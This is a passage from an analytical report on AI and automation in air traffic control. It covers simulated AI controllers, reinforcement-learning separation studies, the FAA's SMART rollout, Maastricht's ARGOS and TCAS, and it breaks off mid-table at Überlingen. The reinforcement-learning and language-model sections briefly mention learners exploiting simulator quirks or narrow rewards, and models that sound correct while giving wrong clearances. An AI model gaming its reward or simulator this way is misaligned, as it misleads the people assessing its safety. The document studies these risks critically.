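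The assessors were right to fail Hawk for taking risks, even though none led to a loss of separation. Suppose each of its seven lapses had a 1% chance of causing one. A 90-minute exam would then have a 93% chance of showing no losses, yet a sector controlled this way would have one about every 21 hours. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss shows only that the true rate is below about two per hour. An instructor can learn much more in that time by marking technique than by counting losses.

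Hawk is too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others, so more caution alone would not fix it. Procter and colleagues showed controllers both programs at work, with displays of the traffic each program treated as relevant. The controllers thought Hawk was needlessly cautious about an aircraft catching up with a slower one at 12 knots, which closes the gap by only a mile every five minutes. They were also baffled that it kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They often judged that both programs fell short of good controlling. The displays helped them understand the programs, but that understanding did not always lead to trust.

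### How much weight the grades can bear

Grades for technique are only useful if instructors agree on them. To test whether they do, Carvell and colleagues showed each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by software, to at least seven instructors. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is far better than chance, but still moderate enough that the grades can identify a weak candidate without one grade on one run meaning much. Instructors marked software about as consistently as people, which suggests that unfamiliar behaviour did not confuse them.

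The exam was also easier than the one trainees take. The programs sent clearances through a software interface, so they never had to speak or catch mistakes when pilots repeated instructions. Agreements with neighbouring sectors, which a controller may have to renegotiate, were fixed in advance. The researchers also left out warning pilots about nearby traffic and handling aircraft without a working transponder, the failure that mattered most in Thipphavong's safety model. Even a trainee who passes the basic course goes on to more advanced training, not to controlling real traffic.

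The twin's accuracy matters too, because a small error in an aircraft's path can create a conflict or remove one. To check the exam exercises, the researchers replayed clearances that trainees had given on the college's simulator and compared the aircraft's positions in the simulator and the twin. The average error was at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and less than 40 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 miles and 500 feet were unlikely to alter the conflicts. Up to 8% of the aircraft in an exercise exceeded one of those limits, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

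Real airspace is harder to reproduce. For the descending 737-800s, the twin's errors were 27% lower for airspeed and 44% lower for descent rate than those of the industry's standard model, but its descent-rate error was still large, at 566 feet per minute. The twin therefore generates a range of plausible paths for each aircraft, so that a program can't rely on one exact prediction. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence that would show the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but state that they do not yet claim to have shown it. Some uses need less proof because small errors in a simulated descent endanger nobody, such as assessing applicants for controller training, which NATS (2026) reports doing with the technology in autumn 2025.

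### Software that learns by trial and error

Hawk and Falcon don't learn from experience, but programs trained by reinforcement learning do. Such a program repeatedly observes the state of the traffic, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, then adjusts itself to earn more reward in total. Its designers decide what it can observe, what it can do and what earns a reward, but they don't write rules for resolving conflicts.

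Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained a network to separate low-altitude aircraft that can hover. Their design has the usual three parts:

- State: the aircraft's own speed and how far that is from its desired speed, plus the distance, direction and relative velocity of every other aircraft.
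- Action: once a second, speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or hold the current speed.
- Reward: positive for flying near the desired speed when there is no conflict, negative when the present courses and speeds predict a loss of separation, more negative as aircraft get closer within 5 nautical miles, and −100 for coming within 500 feet.

After training on about 75 days of simulated traffic, the best version averaged 0.002 near-collisions per episode over 1,000 episodes. If a typical episode has ten aircraft crossing the sector for half an hour each, that is one near-collision every 2,500 flight hours. At that rate, a country with 2 million flight hours a year would have 800 near-collisions annually. Pairs of aircraft also spent a total of about 11 minutes per episode closer than the 5-mile minimum, and 26 minutes when the routes were random. Aziz and Wei partly blame the fact that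 the software could only change speeds, which is fair, since a controller with the same restriction would struggle too.

A learned program can also depend heavily on good data. The delivery drones that Zongo and Wei simulated had 0.02 near-collisions per episode with accurate positions and 0.67 with the worst satellite data. Giving the program a worst-case picture of the traffic prevented most of the near-collisions that occurred with bad data, but raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.08 when the data were good. Overriding individual speed changes barely helped, but engineers can prove that this safeguard obeys its rule, so a regulator might find it easier to approve.

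Bluebird has also trained a program by reinforcement learning. Training is easier with a few small actions, such as a 10-degree turn, but a program that turns aircraft in 10-degree steps would overload the radio frequency with instructions. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) penalised frequent instructions during training, and the program learned to give them in short bursts as a result. A separate step then merges each burst, so three left turns of 10 degrees become "turn left 30 degrees". With five actions to choose from, the program navigated about as well as one trained with 37. But it controlled turns for at most two aircraft, both at the same level, and climbs and descents for only one, so it is much further than Hawk from running a sector.

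The same researchers criticise the simplified problems in much of the academic work. Many studies keep every aircraft at one level, which removes the climbs and descents that controllers find hardest, and few limit the number of instructions. Even a study that allowed level changes and busier traffic penalised only losses of separation, so its program could learn moves that controllers would consider extremely unsafe. Such studies overstate readiness because both the task and the definition of success are too easy. Hawk and Falcon would have scored perfectly on safety if the examiners had counted only losses of separation.

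### Agent Mallard and fixed routes

Changing the airspace can also make the problem easier. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a program being developed within Bluebird. It is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side. The program therefore chooses between a few lanes, levels and speeds, whereas one that turns aircraft in five-degree steps without such lanes has 72 headings and about 20 levels to consider for each aircraft.

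Every few seconds, Mallard takes the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour in the twin, with different winds and slow responses from pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which all radio contact fails and every aircraft continues to follow its last clearance. A plan that works only with further radio contact counts as unsafe, which builds the idea of ensured separation into the program.

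If the simulation shows a conflict, Mallard tries solutions from a ranked list. For the head-on pair at 35,000 feet, its first choice is to move each airliner into the lane on its own left. The lanes are 3.5 miles either side of the centreline, so the airliners pass 7 miles apart. Each should stay within a mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between them. Mallard then simulates the whole sector again. If the lane change has brought one airliner too close to a third aircraft, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too. If it still has no safe plan after three changes, it goes back a step and tries the next solution on the list, such as a descent. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft.

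Mallard's clearances depend on events rather than times. For example, one airliner returns to its route once the other has passed, so the plan still works if the wind delays both aircraft. The list of solutions also makes Mallard's choices easy for a controller to follow.

If every combination fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues rightly count this as a failure in their tests, because a person would have to take over the traffic that the program could not handle. The evidence so far is preliminary. Controllers who talked through examples found the logic familiar, and Mallard resolved conflicts in a few simple exercises, but it has not been tested on the full exam. Mallard also assumes that storms do not force aircraft off their routes.

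### Language models on the frequency

General-purpose language models can already talk like controllers. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the controller's role, using the pilot's transmissions from a transcript of a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. Another model graded samples of the replies from 1 to 5. The nine averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns properly but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert who regraded some of the replies was more generous, scoring correctness about a point higher, but also rated it the weakest skill.

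The experiment is weak evidence about whether a language model could control traffic. The models had no radar picture or live weather, and a human controller with only the transcript would also have had to guess. The models tested ranged from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models have since overtaken them. The more lasting result is the gap between how correct the models sounded and how correct they were. A supervisor listening to the frequency may be less suspicious of a wrong clearance if it comes in perfect phraseology.

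A less risky design has a conventional program find safe solutions and uses the language model only to filter or rank them according to the controller's request. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes several such systems. It also lists the usual weaknesses of language models in this role, including invented facts, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and slow answers. Slowness may be the least serious of these, since every model in the San Francisco test typically replied in under two seconds and UK radar updates every six seconds.

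### Would better AI close the gap?

AI has improved a great deal since January 2025, and further progress will probably soon fix some of these programs' shortcomings. Planning further ahead, running an optimiser fast enough, learning to handle 15 aircraft instead of two, and choosing the right instruction from a radar picture are all matters of capability. Ensuring separation is largely a matter of capability too, because engineers can write the standard down and test a program against it, as Mallard's simulated radio failure shows. At least one program will probably be able to pass the basic exam within a few years.

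But passing would add only another 90 minutes of evidence. In the earlier example, fully autonomous software needed 3 billion flight hours without a dangerous clearance to show that it met the limit. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed. With 15 aircraft in the sector, that is 750 flight hours per hour, so a thousand copies could finish in under six months if the program kept up. But those hours would show how the program performs in the twin, and the twin would have to accurately simulate the rare events that cause accidents. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and aircraft straying into the airspace to future work.

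A more capable program does not make the twin more accurate, and it may make the twin's errors matter more, because a powerful learner or optimiser can find plans that work only because of a quirk in the simulation. AI can help with part of this problem. Bluebird's researchers already use language models to turn written descriptions into new traffic scenarios, but someone still has to check that real aircraft would behave as the scenarios assume.

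The obvious next step is to run the programs in shadow trials. Richard Cannon, who leads NATS's research on Bluebird, told IBTimes UK that the project aimed to begin these trials by its end in 2026. Keane and colleagues described the live data link as still in development. Shadow trials would test the programs against real winds and real pilots, but they can only run in real time.

The evidence needed also depends on what the software will be used for, which nobody has settled. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two possible uses, one human-on-the-loop and one human-in-the-loop. Bluebird's exam measures how well the software controls traffic alone. Either use would also require measuring how often the controller catches the software's mistakes, and no improvement in the software can provide that measurement.

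## Automation in operation and under development

Hawk and Falcon have controlled only simulated aircraft. The automation used with real airliners does much less. It warns controllers of conflicts or helps managers spread traffic out hours ahead. People decide what to do with most of its output, although EUROCONTROL's slot program sends out take-off times by itself. So far, only small drones fly under services that keep aircraft apart with no controller involved.

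| System | What it does | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFACTS (NATS) | Predicts conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead | The controller | In service |
| SMART (FAA) | Recommends routes and times that avoid congestion | FAA specialists, then local managers | In service across the US |
| ARGOS (Maastricht), complex traffic | Proposes conflict-free clearances | The controller | In development |
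| ARGOS (Maastricht), basic traffic | Issues clearances itself | The software | In development |
| Drone traffic services | Accept or refuse flight plans so that drones don't meet | The software | In service in some areas |

### Software that finds conflicts

NATS brought iFACTS into service at its Swanwick control centre in 2011, replacing the paper strips on which controllers wrote each flight's details. For every flight, the program combines the radar position, the flight plan, the forecast wind, a model of the aircraft's performance and the clearances the controller has typed in. It calculates each aircraft's path up to 18 minutes ahead and compares the paths two at a time. A chart then shows the controller which pairs of aircraft may come too close, how soon and how near.

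Controllers can also test a clearance before issuing it. In an earlier example, an airliner at 38,000 feet had to descend to 30,000 across the path of another at 34,000. If the controller enters 30,000 as a trial clearance and the tool allows for a slow descent, a warning appears. The warning disappears if the controller enters 35,000 instead. But the controller has to think of 35,000, because the tool only checks solutions and doesn't suggest them.

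It is hard to choose how much uncertainty the tool should allow for. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, so a tool that wrongly flags only 2% of them will have about two false warnings on the screen at any time. If the designers allow for less uncertainty, the false warnings disappear but the tool starts to miss aircraft that descend unusually slowly. The prediction also depends on the clearance the controller types. If the controller says one level and types another, the prediction will be wrong, at least until the aircraft visibly departs from it. Most radar centres therefore also have a separate short-term alert, which simply extends the aircraft's current tracks by about two minutes.

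Tools of this kind probably reduce workload, as conflict-detection software did in NASA's 2015 experiment. A provider can then let more aircraft into each sector, which was one reason NATS wanted iFACTS. But managers set a sector's declared capacity, so raising it shows that they trust the tool and is only weak evidence that the sector is as safe as before.

Extra traffic can also cancel a tool's safety benefit. The number of aircraft pairs that could conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft, so 15% more traffic means about 32% more potential conflicts. If the tool halves the chance of missing each one, the sector is still safer than it was. At about 41% more traffic, the number of potential conflicts doubles, which cancels the benefit.

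Losses of separation are usually too rare for a comparison of counts before and after the tool arrives to show whether it made a difference. Suppose a centre has 20 losses in the year before and 14 in the year after. That fall could easily be luck, since two years with the same underlying risk would often differ by five or six. The centre would need several years of data, but the traffic, airspace and staff would also change over that time.

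### What SMART does

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* performs flow management rather than tactical control. An FAA fact sheet of the same name describes it as a "planning layer" that predicts demand, capacity and the effects of weather. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The fact sheet also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which has probably misled some readers. A conflict here is a clash of plans, such as more flights due in a sector than its controllers can handle, not two airliners on a collision course. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford was clearer in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), where he spoke of "thousands of scheduling conflicts" that staff manage every day.

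The FAA awarded the contract on June 22, 2026 to Air Space Intelligence, a small technology company. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. It covers two connected systems. Flow Management Data and Services will become the core system of the FAA's Command Center, which balances traffic across the country, and SMART is an enhancement within it. The FAA says staff currently have to find weather, airport capacity and other data in separate systems, often across many screens and spreadsheets.

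Air Space Intelligence had already built a similar tool for airlines. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan routes for about 1,500 flights a day, have used its Flyways software since 2021, according to *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). Flyways predicts weather and traffic and suggests routes, and the dispatcher picks one. The airline told Rose that the software saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. That is less than two gallons per flight, so the savings presumably come from a small share of flights. Alaska also reports saving tens of thousands of hours of flight time, which is hard to reconcile with a million gallons a year unless the hours have accumulated over several years.

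Flyways is reasonable evidence that the predictions are useful, but an airline has an easier problem than the FAA. Airline dispatchers optimise their own flights and take everyone else's as given. The FAA has to balance all flights at once, and a shortcut that suits one airline may fill a sector that another needs. Skeptics quoted by Rose doubt that the technology will scale up, partly because US airspace is the busiest and most complex in the world.

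### Who can refuse a recommendation

SMART analyses about 200 data streams, a figure that the FAA gave in the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. They include weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, sets out what happens next:

1. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
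2. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that control the airspace concerned.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to act on them.

SMART is therefore human-in-the-loop, and it gives people more say than EUROCONTROL's slot program does. Local managers can refuse, but the controllers at the radar screens have to handle whatever traffic the managers accept.

Approval should be a stronger check here than in tactical control. A manager with hours to consider a new route can telephone the next facility, look at the forecast again or wait, while the supervisor in the head-on example had 40 seconds. Managers also know things that the software may not, such as which sector is training a new controller that afternoon.

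Having several people review each recommendation, however, adds less protection than it appears to if they all use the same forecast. The protection also depends on workload. If SMART eventually produced 2,000 recommendations a day, ten specialists on duty for 16 hours would have less than five minutes for each, and the managers at the end of the review chain might well assume that somebody in Washington had already checked.

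### From Washington to the whole country

The FAA began using SMART on September 21, 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reported that the agency said SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. Daleo (2026), in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, reported that the tool can in principle find problems weeks ahead, but that the launch focused on same-day delays. Daleo also reported a plan to expand gradually across the country by 2027.

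The expansion came much sooner. On November 10 the FAA told the magazine FLYING that SMART was active in the airspace of all 22 en route centres (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's SMART AI System Now Active at All 22 ARTCCs*). "Active" is a broad term, and it doesn't mean that every centre was already acting on recommendations. All of the results published that day came from the Washington area.

The only results so far come from the FAA, which stated on November 10 that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The savings total 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days. SMART helped with between three and four reroutes a day, a very small number for three large airports.

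The average savings are also uncertain because they depend on what each flight would have done without SMART, which nobody can observe. Traffic managers have always rerouted flights around storms, so they would have found some of the 180 routes without the tool. The averages cover only the rerouted flights, so they leave out any delay those flights caused to others. The figures could still be right, and 10 minutes is a plausible saving from avoiding a queue. A better evaluation would compare delays for all flights on similar days with and without SMART.

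Time and fuel savings cannot show whether SMART is safe, because they would look excellent until a sector became overloaded. A bad recommendation won't usually put two aircraft on a collision course, because a controller still separates them, but it can leave that controller with too many aircraft to monitor. For example, SMART might predict that a sector will have room for five more flights, and managers might accept them before a storm pushes other traffic into the same sector. A controller who can safely monitor 15 aircraft would then have 20.

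To measure this, the FAA would have to count how often traffic exceeded the limit in the sectors that received rerouted flights. By the rule of three, even 180 reroutes without an overload would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 60 causes one. If reroutes continued at the rate of the first 50 days, one in 60 would mean an overload about every 17 days, and more often as use grows.

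Figures for reroutes and gallons of fuel are not evidence that SMART makes flying safer either, although it is reasonable to expect that it could, since flow management is meant to prevent overloaded sectors.

### The dispute in Congress

Democrats in Congress objected to SMART from the start. On the day of the launch, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is near Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on October 2 that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later, Beyer co-led a letter asking for a pause.

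The Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published that letter, dated October 9 and signed by more than two dozen lawmakers, who wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had heard that some frontline staff received only a few days' notice of the launch or none. They were particularly unhappy that the FAA had begun in Washington, where an airliner and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people.

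Much of the letter consists of questions, and several of them are good ones by the standards of a safety case:

- Did the FAA carry out its normal safety risk assessment, and did somebody sign it?
- How well does SMART perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- Can staff override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and does the FAA record when they do?
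- What results would make the planned 90-day evaluation a success?

The question about overrides may be the most useful. If the FAA recorded each refusal and the reason for it, it would gradually learn how often SMART is wrong and how often people notice. If managers accepted nearly every recommendation, the log alone would not show whether the recommendations were good or the managers were not checking them carefully. But because flow management is slow, someone could later compare the accepted recommendations with what the traffic did.

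The lawmakers also asked whether the government considers SMART "high-impact" AI. A White House memorandum places AI used in traffic control systems in that category, which requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside the category because it is a planning tool, not a control system. That may be correct, but a provider that wanted to avoid the extra work would make the same argument, just as it might describe a conflict resolver as advisory to qualify for EASA's lower levels.

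On October 13 most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that they worried it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Language models are known to hallucinate, but whether this applies to SMART depends on which models it contains, which the lawmakers had also asked. If SMART invented a storm, the specialists and the local managers would both have to miss the error before it affected a flight, and the flight would then take a longer route than necessary. An invented gap in a real storm would be more serious, though pilots and controllers have their own weather information.

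Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had given the administration's general answer at the launch: "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." The tool, he said, only provides better information. This is accurate, and it explains why an error in SMART is less dangerous than an error in tactical control, but it doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about how the FAA tested the information that the human relies on. The controllers' union, which the FAA left out of the design and testing, had its own objections.

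The FAA then expanded SMART on day 50 of what the lawmakers had understood to be a 90-day evaluation in Washington. Pope noted that the November 10 announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, wrote again on November 24. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, they had still received no "substantive information" showing that the FAA had validated the system properly. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and how air traffic control would keep working if it failed. They also raised reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace, and asked for a reply by November 30. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop that occurred three days after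 the expansion, because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

The lawmakers have a stronger case for requesting documents than for requesting a pause. Pausing SMART would prevent little immediate danger, because it makes only a few recommendations a day, several people can reject each one, and controllers still separate the aircraft. If the FAA completed its ordinary risk assessment, publishing it would take almost no effort. Expanding a system before explaining it would also be a bad habit to carry over to software that issues clearances.

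### How ARGOS would control traffic

The Maastricht control centre's ARGOS system is designed to send clearances itself in simple traffic and propose them to a controller in complex traffic. The centre had a prototype by 2023.

ARGOS finds solutions with heuristics (rules of thumb that engineers write by hand) rather than machine learning. According to Hendrickx in *ADVANCED AUTOMATION IN ATC AT EUROCONTROL MAASTRICHT UAC*, the program should try to send each aircraft straight to its exit point from the sector, let it climb as soon as possible and keep it high as long as possible before it descends. It should also try to keep aircraft inside the centre's own airspace and deliver them to the next sector in a workable sequence.

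Safety comes before all of these preferences. The required spacing grows with the prediction time, so ARGOS could accept a direct route that would bring two airliners within 7 miles of each other in one minute, but must reject it if they would be that close in eight minutes. The program must then look for another solution, such as a turn or a different level.

Hendrickx also requires solutions to be stable. A program that recalculates with every radar update can easily recommend a left turn, then a right turn, then the left turn again as the wind estimate changes. Neither controllers nor pilots could follow such advice. The more advanced requirements include avoiding active military areas and areas where aircraft form contrails, and resolving several interactions together.

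Machine learning has a supporting role. Aircraft climb and descend at very different rates. Hendrickx describes models that would predict an aircraft's climb rate, descent rate and speed from its type, airline and route, and from the temperature. Predicting descent rates is a good use for a neural network because engineers can check millions of predictions against what aircraft did. Hendrickx's plans also include models that would train online. The FAA calls these "learning" AI, and they are harder to assure.

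The heuristics have an advantage with regulators because engineers can trace each decision to a rule. ARGOS might therefore count as conventional software under EASA's draft guidance, and Hendrickx expected to certify it through the existing process. But traceable decisions aren't necessarily safe. Hawk also follows hand-written rules, and an examiner failed it twice on safety.

ARGOS would also check whether crews follow its clearances. When it sends a new level by data link, the ground system checks the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot, which the aircraft transmits by radio. Suppose ARGOS clears the westbound airliner in the head-on pair from 35,000 feet to 34,000 and the crew select 33,000 by mistake. A controller watching the radar would notice only when the airliner passed through 34,000, at least 40 seconds after it began to descend, whereas ARGOS could detect the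 error almost at once. For turns, it would compare the clearance with the route planned in the aircraft's own computer. ARGOS would therefore do the last of ICAO's four steps, monitoring the result, better than a person can, as long as the aircraft's equipment keeps transmitting.

### The case for skipping the monitoring stage

Maastricht's engineers rejected the gradual approach normally expected of a provider, in which software advises controllers, then acts while they watch, then acts alone. Hendrickx borrows from the debate about self-driving cars to compare two paths towards full automation.

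On the first path, the provider hands more and more functions to software across all traffic. Eventually the software makes most of the decisions and controllers only monitor it. Hendrickx considers this stage inevitable on the first path and wants to avoid it. On the second path, which Maastricht chose, the provider fully automates a small, simple part of the traffic early, then expands that part as it gains experience. Controllers keep handling the rest with better tools. Either a person or software controls each flight, and nobody spends a shift monitoring software that rarely fails.

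Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 experiment and Bainbridge's argument both support the premise that people monitor poorly. At Maastricht, controllers found the work boring when traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the centre used intensive training to keep them competent. The second path also resembles the flight-based automation that de Rooij tested with Maastricht's controllers.

Hendrickx's argument against the monitoring stage is partly true by definition, because he describes it as a stage that engineers develop "without a sufficient consideration of operator needs", and any stage built that way would be bad. A supervisor with regular spells of manual control, clear displays and a fixed deadline for the software to act would have a better job than the one he rejects, and he doesn't explain why engineers couldn't design it.

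Removing a poor monitor also doesn't make the software safer, and even a supervisor who catches only one dangerous clearance in five provides some protection. The better defence of Maastricht's plan is that, with nobody watching the software, engineers can't write a safety case that relies on somebody noticing its mistakes, and they have to limit it to traffic it can handle.

Simple traffic is easier to automate. Three aircraft form only three pairs, compared with 105 for fifteen aircraft, and a nearly empty sector almost always has a free level or a clear direction to turn. Engineers can examine a much larger share of the possible situations, and a simulator has fewer interactions to model accurately.

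Starting with simple traffic does not shorten live testing, however. In the earlier example, a country with 2 million flight hours a year would accept one uncaught dangerous clearance per billion hours, or one every 500 years. Suppose 1% of its traffic, or 20,000 flight hours a year, is simple enough to automate. If the country still accepts one dangerous clearance in 500 years from that traffic, the software may produce one per 10 million hours, a rate a hundred times higher. By the rule of three, it then needs 30 million hours of testing instead of 3 billion, which cuts the work for a simulator a hundredfold. But simple traffic supplies only 20,000 hours a year, so a live test would still take 1,500 years, the same as with all traffic.

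The plan also depends on sorting the traffic correctly, and Hendrickx wants ARGOS itself to decide whether a situation is basic. If it wrongly classifies a complex situation as basic, the software takes on traffic it can't handle and the controller loses the chance to stop it. A cautious rule would treat any doubtful case as complex, but it would wake the controller more often. A basic situation can also become complex. A flight that was alone at two o'clock may have other aircraft near it ten minutes later, so somebody has to be ready to take it back. If a controller must sit at the screen all night in case that happens, the plan has in effect brought back the monitoring stage.

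Maastricht's engineers did consider who would be liable. Hendrickx expects responsibility to move from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and the legal question to change from whether somebody was negligent to whether the product was defective. This is fairer to controllers than blaming them for clearances that software sent, but it gives manufacturers a reason to define "basic" very narrowly.

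### Drone traffic without controllers

Drone traffic management is more automated than any of these systems, because no controller takes part in ordinary flights. The US version is called unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM), and the EU's is called U-space. Companies usually supply the service, rather than a national service provider, under the regulator's rules.

For a drone delivery, the operator's software might describe the planned flight as a chain of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A traffic service compares these blocks with those of every flight already accepted, including flights that use a competing service. If none overlap, the service accepts the plan and reserves the blocks for that drone for those times. If any overlap, the new flight normally has to change its route or wait, unless it has priority, as an ambulance drone might. During the flight,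 software can track the drone and warn other operators if it leaves its blocks.

In July 2024 the FAA authorised two companies, Wing and Zipline, to make deliveries around Dallas with drones flying in shared airspace, out of their pilots' sight. In Europe, Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023. It requires drone operators in airspace that a country has designated as U-space to use services for identification, flight authorisation, and information about local restrictions and other traffic.

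Drone flight authorisation is fully autonomous by the definitions used for airliners, because software decides whether one flight plan conflicts with another and no person approves or watches the decision. But the software does most of this work before take-off. Controllers separate airliners a few minutes ahead as traffic develops, while drone services try to arrange flight plans so that nobody has to separate the drones in flight.

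Some lessons from drone traffic management apply to conventional air traffic control. Competing drone companies can exchange flight plans automatically and agree on who gives way, which conventional air traffic control still often settles by telephone. Requiring every participant to share its intentions in a standard form also helps. Much of the difficulty in NASA's Moderate stage arose because only half the aircraft were on data link, whereas a drone service can refuse anyone who isn't connected.

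Reserving airspace in advance would be wasteful for airliners, however. A European flight with a take-off slot may leave from five minutes before the slot time to ten minutes after it. An airliner covers 8 miles a minute, so a reservation made before departure would need to be 120 miles long to allow for that 15-minute window. Controllers manage with 5 miles because they wait until they know where the aircraft is. A drone that flies a mile a minute over a few miles of suburb needs far less room, and its operator can hold it on the ground until the blocks of airspace are free.

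Drones can also fail more safely. Many can hover, turn back or land in a field if the service stops, and an operator can cancel deliveries when storms approach. An airliner has to keep flying, often around the same storms that disrupted the traffic plan. The consequences of a collision differ even more. Two delivery drones that collide destroy equipment and may injure someone below, while a collision between two airliners can kill hundreds of people. A safety record that justifies expanding drone deliveries would be many orders of magnitude too short for airliners.

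For the same reason, drone rules leave the separation of crewed aircraft to a controller where U-space lies inside controlled airspace. Air traffic control can temporarily close part of the U-space to drones so that a crewed aircraft can pass, and the drone service then moves its traffic out of the way.

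## What accidents and outages show about each design

Airliners, like drones, can receive instructions that no controller has approved. US rules have required larger airliners to carry automatic collision avoidance equipment since the end of 1993. If the equipment issues an instruction to climb, the crew must climb even if the controller has just told them to descend. This is the main case in passenger aviation where an automated instruction takes priority over the controller's. The priority was unclear until 2002, when two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew followed the equipment's instruction and the other followed the controller's.

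### How TCAS works without the controller

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the second generation of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It needs no ground equipment because it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out each one's distance from the time the reply takes. The reply also contains the aircraft's altitude, and a directional antenna gives its approximate bearing. Every second, TCAS recalculates the time until each aircraft will be at its closest.

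The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, lists the time limits for TCAS alerts in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Above 20,000 feet, a traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before the closest point. The crew hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but do not manoeuvre. A resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb", comes at 35 seconds. The pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can increase the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the instruction.

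When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres over a data link between their transponders. The first unit to select a climb signals the other, which must then select a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its selection. The controller takes no part in this and may learn of it only when a pilot reports it by radio.

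Two airliners approaching head-on at 35,000 feet would receive TCAS resolution advisories when they were almost 9 miles apart, about 15 seconds before they lost separation. A controller who notices a conflict late is therefore likely to issue instructions at about the same time as TCAS issues its advisories.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, also coordinates climbs and descents. TCAS chooses them using rules that engineers wrote. For ACAS X, engineers model how aircraft are likely to move, and a computer calculates in advance which advisory is expected to best limit both collisions and unnecessary alerts in each situation. The equipment then looks up that advisory in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, cites FAA simulation studies in which the airliner version improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%. The standard for that version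 was ready in 2018, but no airline was using it when the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) came out in January.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner was flying west with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north with two. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their courses crossed near Überlingen on Lake Constance. The Swiss control centre at Zurich was responsible for this part of German airspace.

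Zurich had two controllers on the night shift, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other covered two workstations with different radio frequencies. Technicians were reorganising the centre's sectors and had put the radar into a fallback mode. It still showed aircraft, but it no longer matched new ones to their flight plans automatically or displayed conflict warnings. The controller did not realise that the visual warning was off. The fallback mode also required controllers to keep aircraft 7 miles apart instead of 5. The technicians had also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone had a fault.

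For most of the last five minutes, the controller was concentrating on a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen and on trying to phone the airport there. The table covers the final two minutes.

| Time (UTC) | Controllers | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A controller in Karlsruhe sees a conflict alert and tries to telephone Zurich, without success | Level at 36,000 feet | Level at 36,000 feet |
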